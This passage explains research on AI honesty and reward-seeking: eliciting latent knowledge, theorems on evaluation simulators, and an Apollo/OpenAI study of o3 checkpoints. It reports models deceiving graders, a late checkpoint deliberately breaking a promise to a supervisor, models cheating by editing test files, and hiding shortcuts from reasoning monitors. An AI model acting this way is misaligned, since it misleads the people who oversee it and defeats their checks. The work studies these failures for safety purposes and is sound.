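Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that readings of a network's internals are too fragile to show what it believes. A probe for truth might equally be detecting what is "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts". An internal state could also represent something the model only accepts for practical purposes, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. People can tell whether someone believes a claim or only accepts it by changing the stakes and the evidence and seeing what that person does. Friedman and Duede think researchers need to study models in the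 same way, across many situations.

This is right about probes that only predict labels. Arvan's argument about finite evidence also applies to interventions, but finite evidence can still rule out the interpretations that matter. Ordinary scores on training pairs exclude none of the five models in the table at the start. Setting confidence to zero divides them into three groups, and then setting correctness to zero leaves one model. These interventions can rule out the interpretation "it rewards confidence", although no experiment can rule out contrived rules like grue.

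The interventions depend on naming the internal values correctly, and any of these names could be wrong. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) borrows four checks from psychology for testing them. A measure of a concept should give consistent results when the same thing is presented in different ways, stay the same when irrelevant features change, relate to other quantities as expected for that concept, and affect what the model does. Von Klinski and colleagues' bracket test is a check of the second kind, and most older probes failed it badly.

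Developers can also use internal findings to choose which behavioural tests to run. After researchers found the "Thank you" feature in a preference model, they added the phrase to correct answers about capital cities, and the scores rose. They could have run that test without examining the network's internals, but someone would have had to think of trying that phrase.

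## When the rival concept is the evaluator's own judgement

Nearly every method of separating two concepts depends on a person who can correctly judge cases where they differ. To separate correctness from confidence, for example, an evaluator has to recognise that a hesitant answer is correct. Such methods fail when the rival concept is the evaluator's own judgement, because "true" and "judged true" differ only where the evaluator is wrong, and there the evaluator supplies the wrong label. The same is true of "good" and "rewarded". The evaluator may be a person, a set of automated tests, or a reward model that scores a policy.

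Wrong labels on separating cases do more harm than having no labels for those cases. Suppose an evaluator is wrong about 2% of statements, always of one recognisable kind, such as those that contradict a popular textbook. One hypothesis is that the labels track the truth with a 2% chance of random error, and another is that they track what the evaluator believes. A correct label has probability 0.98 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so it barely changes the odds. A mistaken label has probability 0.02 under the first and 1 under the second, so each mistake moves the odds by 50 to 1 towards the evaluator's beliefs. In the worked example, one separating pair moved the odds by 9 to 1 towards correctness. Here the separating cases are evidence against the intended concept, so collecting more of them moves the odds further from it.

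Sometimes another source is more accurate than the evaluator. A bug that an engineer missed may crash the program a month later, and the crash reveals the code's correct label. But the new source also misses some errors. Once it supplies the labels, it becomes the evaluator, and the two concepts still differ wherever it is wrong.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known formulation of this problem. It came from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. The title refers to getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot observe.

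"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the machinery. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the misleading video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering.

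The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would get all of these right. One, the direct translator, translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

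| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera shows it | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera, undetectably altered, still shows it | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two rows can appear in training with reliable labels. If the third row appears, the people labelling it answer "Yes", which favours the human simulator.

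Christiano and colleagues look for better data by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a world where it fails. The builder first proposes having one person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the labels. The operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software while the observer checks only three others. A reporter that imitates the observer would get this case wrong. One that imitates a person who checks all hundred would get it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

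The builder then gives the people AI assistants that help them learn new science. The breaker replies that training a network may discover some things with far less effort than anyone would need to explain them, so human understanding could lag behind what the predictor has learned, even with as much effort as is practical. Finally, the builder has people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model might have no component corresponding to "diamond", in which case nobody could use it to label anything about diamonds.

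Each proposal pushes back the point at which "true" and "judged true" separate without removing it. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn to training penalties that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit all the data:

- A penalty on complexity might work because the human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the simulator's size is fixed, and the dictionary grows with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler.
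- A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues find it less decisive. If the training questions required very hard inferences, the translator could save time by reusing work the predictor had already done.
- A penalty for using the predictor's last steps might catch the simulator, which needs the finished video. But imagine a thief who first alters the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can establish that nobody will notice before it establishes whether the theft happens, so a reporter can answer "Yes" early and be wrong.

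*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for new proposals, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories consistent with the video. Its answers vary with the internal state but still do not depend on where the diamond is.

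Under the rules of the game, a proposal fails if it fails in any conceivable world, however unlikely. The counterexamples therefore show that none of these penalties guarantees a direct translator, but they do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Truthful and honest answers

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned this problem into mathematics. They define an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if it reports what the agent considers most likely. If $o$ is what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ gives the probabilities according to the agent's own model of the world, then the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

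$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y.$$

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes follow them into a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly suspects that excellent linesmen have taken bribes and overrules them. This referee is also honest, but makes false calls because of a bad model of the world rather than a lack of information.

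Honest and truthful answers coincide when an agent's observations are enough to settle the question and the agent is capable enough to use them, because its best guess is then always right. Even a less well-informed agent does best by giving its honest best guess if the reward depends on the truth. Developers could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, without seeing the agent's beliefs. In practice, however, they can reward only the answers that an evaluator accepts as true.

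An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would mark as right, whether or not it believes that answer. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. In the same paper's code-labelling example, an honest agent labels a program "incorrect" when it detects a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, while an evaluation simulator labels the program "correct".

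Economists have long known how to give people an incentive to be honest. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues explain that this does not solve their problem, because the auction works by making the bidder's payoff depend on the bid, so the auctioneer has to hand over the object. Developers want an agent that stays honest when a user asks it a question and no reward depends on the answer.

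### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the best guess about what the evaluator will accept differs from the best guess about what is true, given everything the agent observes.

The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator, so the best policy gives the evaluator's answer wherever that answer is predictable. A robustly capable agent follows the best policy by definition, so it gives an answer it does not believe when the evaluator is predictably wrong.

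Suppose some of the programs contain a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. The agent always recognises the fault but cannot tell which instances the engineer will miss. If the engineer misses 40% of them, the honest answer, "incorrect", is still the one most likely to match the engineer's label. If the engineer misses 60%, the agent matches more labels by calling every program with a race condition "correct", including the 40% that the engineer would have caught. A reward model that predicts probabilities is affected at lower miss rates. When the engineer misses 40%, it already learns to treat such programs as 40% likely to be correct.

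The theorem assumes that the agent is exactly optimal in training and that it knows better than the evaluator. If learnable mistakes affect one question in a thousand, an honest agent earns at least 99.9% of the simulator's reward, so a training method that finds only nearly optimal agents could produce either. The agent must also know better than the evaluator, because otherwise its wrong answers would be honest errors. To support this second assumption, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that can adapt optimally to enough changes in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. That theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects only its reward.

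Random mistakes are different. If an engineer mislabels 2% of programs through unpredictable slips, the truth is still the best guess about each label. An honest agent loses 2% of its reward, but so does every other agent.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Developers might respond to Theorem 5.1 by training only on questions that the evaluator always gets right. Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is never wrong in training but is wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

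Friedl and colleagues prove this by defining two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for the answer most likely to be true, and the other for matching the evaluator. In training the evaluator is always right, so the two goals have the same best policies. Outside training the evaluator gets at least one question wrong, and on that question the best policy for one goal gets no reward under the other. These two facts are the premises of Lemma 1, the general result about goals that coincide in training, so the theorem follows.

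This argument requires only the weak form of indifference described earlier, that the developers cannot rule out either agent, and not the result about causal models. With perfect feedback, failure is therefore no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible, and its probability is unknown.

Both theorems make the developers' problem easier by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. An agent with no variable for "diamond" would be harder to question, and it is unclear what an honest answer from it would be.

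### Two ways out

Theorem 5.2 does not apply to a training method that favours honest agents over simulators. Favouring some agents over others on different grounds is not enough. For example, Friedl and colleagues describe a method that keeps training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability. This method favours capable agents over incapable ones, but the honest agent and the simulator both pass. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were attempts to create a preference for honesty. Before fine-tuning, training on documents that explain why honesty matters might also create one, as similar documents did for other values. The SmartVault example gives some reason for optimism, because the predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond, and reporting it may be easier than simulating a person. Nobody has shown that this holds in general.

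Developers could also base the feedback on the model's internals. The impossibility result covers feedback that depends only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues list interpretability methods among the directions for future work. If a developer could identify from these internals what the model represents as most likely, the training reward could depend on whether the model's answer matched it, and the evaluator would not have to know the truth.

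The available tools are not yet good enough to separate truth from the evaluator's judgement. Truth probes learn from statements that people have labelled, so a probe can track "judged true" instead of "true". Using a probe to set rewards also makes it an evaluator. If its mistakes are predictable, training will favour a model that exploits them, either by giving false answers that the probe classifies as true or by changing its internal activity so that the probe misclassifies it.

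### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A developer may also want to know whether an existing model has learned to follow its evaluator. The usual test, moving the coin, is hard to apply during training because the evaluator still decides the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI systems for deception) and OpenAI instead changed what the model believed about its evaluator.

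Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its evaluator, called a grader, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right did so in training, but nothing suggests that it represented a grader. A late version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a clearer example of reward-seeking. A user asked it for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and disregarded the user's request.

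Statements in a prompt make a poor test, however, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and choose what the user prefers, expecting the real grader to reward it. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as fact. The model then tends to act as if the claim were true, even though the prompt doesn't state it. The documents described what various parties preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model could not copy a behaviour from them.

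The preferences concerned three neutral choices in Python code: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact one-line expression) or an explicit loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. Because neither option was better, the experimenters only had to count comprehensions and did not have to judge any answers. Nobody has to know the truth to see whose preference the model follows, which avoids the difficulty raised at the start of this section.

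Changing a single belief is not enough to show whom a model is trying to please. If a model starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions, since the grader presumably rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and saw it in early tests. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions. In these tests, models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

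The solution was to give the grader and another party opposite preferences, then swap those preferences in a second copy of the model. The table shows how three idealised models would behave.

| Beliefs from the documents | Follows the grader | Follows the developer | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers comprehensions | comprehensions | probably comprehensions | usual habit |
| Grader prefers comprehensions, developer prefers loops | comprehensions | loops | usual habit |
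| Grader prefers loops, developer prefers comprehensions | loops | comprehensions | usual habit |

Let $R$ be the share of a model's outputs that have a feature $f$, such as comprehensions. With $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the other party and $\neg f$ for the opposite feature,

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the developer, and 0 for one that ignores both. When averaging over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, instead of the difference in rates. A feature that already appears 98% of the time can rise by at most 2 percentage points, but on the log-odds scale a rise from 98% to 99.5% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 80%.

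### Results from o3 and from models with known dispositions

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions.

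Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or the EU law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on short Python problems, but on two tests, one of ethical dilemmas and one of longer programming exercises, the gap grew for some pairings and was uncertain or slightly negative for others.

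The team then replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing by any means and leaders who demanded honesty. In the other, the roles were reversed. The model had to complete a programming task that required a restricted tool, and could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool.

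| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Reading that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while reading that it rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both drew attention to honesty. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap between the effects of the two sets was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

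In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule that lying counts as failure even when the task succeeds. It then considered how the grader would mark the task, decided to make the promise and break it, and called this deception in its reasoning. The transcript was hand-picked, but it shows that the model did not simply overlook what the leadership wanted.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party every time. For the copy trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users on comprehensions was 81 points. On the three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned very slightly towards the grader.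 The original model had favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users without fully reversing that preference.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained two models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. On comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily than Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of these tricks, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit test files.

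### What caused the change

The experiment gives good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect the late checkpoint's behaviour. The two copies differed in which party held which preference, but the documents were otherwise closely matched in number, length and structure. When the team repeated an earlier version of the fine-tuning five times with different samples of documents, results varied by only 4 to 6 points.

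The conclusion that reinforcement learning made o3 more reward-seeking is less certain, because it rests on a single training run with no comparison run. Later checkpoints might just remember the documents better, and the flat gaps between the other parties do not rule this out. Suppose a model recalls the documents in 20% of tasks and, when it does, sides with the grader 80% of the time. Its gap is $0.2\times(80-20)=12$ points. If it later recalls them in 80% of tasks, the gap rises to 48 points, even though it still sides with the grader 80% of the time when it recalls them. If it sides with users and the leadership equally often, the gap between those two is zero at both stages. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

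The study does not establish which feature of training was responsible. Redwood's models earned rewards for cheating, so their training contained cases where "rewarded" and "intended" differed, and every such case favoured "rewarded". This resembles the situation in Theorem 5.1. The graders in the o3 run may have made similar mistakes, or the model may have learned to follow the graders even where they were right, as Theorem 5.2 allows. Better grading would help much more with the first problem than with the second. Comparing runs that differed only in how often the grader was wrong could help distinguish these possibilities.

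The gap also does not show why a model follows its grader. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification would behave alike while a grader was present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model might also follow the grader partly because it thinks of the grader more often. In another transcript, the late checkpoint remembered the grader's preference for single quotation marks but did not mention the leadership's preference for double ones.

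The results for o3 come from unfinished checkpoints on mostly short programming tasks, not the model OpenAI released. A small gap in another model would be hard to interpret, because the team had to revise its documents many times before the method worked reliably. More capable models might also notice that the documents are false.

### Penalising what a model writes

A model's written reasoning is sometimes the easiest place to see that it is following its grader's judgement, and developers may be tempted to penalise such reasoning. "Takes no shortcuts" and "mentions no shortcuts" coincide as long as the model writes down every shortcut it takes. But the penalty depends only on what the model mentions, so the model can also avoid it by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

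The logic of Theorem 5.1 suggests that such a penalty could teach a model to hide its shortcuts instead of avoiding them. An evaluator that overlooks unmentioned shortcuts makes a predictable mistake, so the model gets more reward for hiding a shortcut than for admitting it.

Written reasoning can be incomplete without any such penalty. In tests where the prompt revealed a grader's preference, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% they acted on the preference without writing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.
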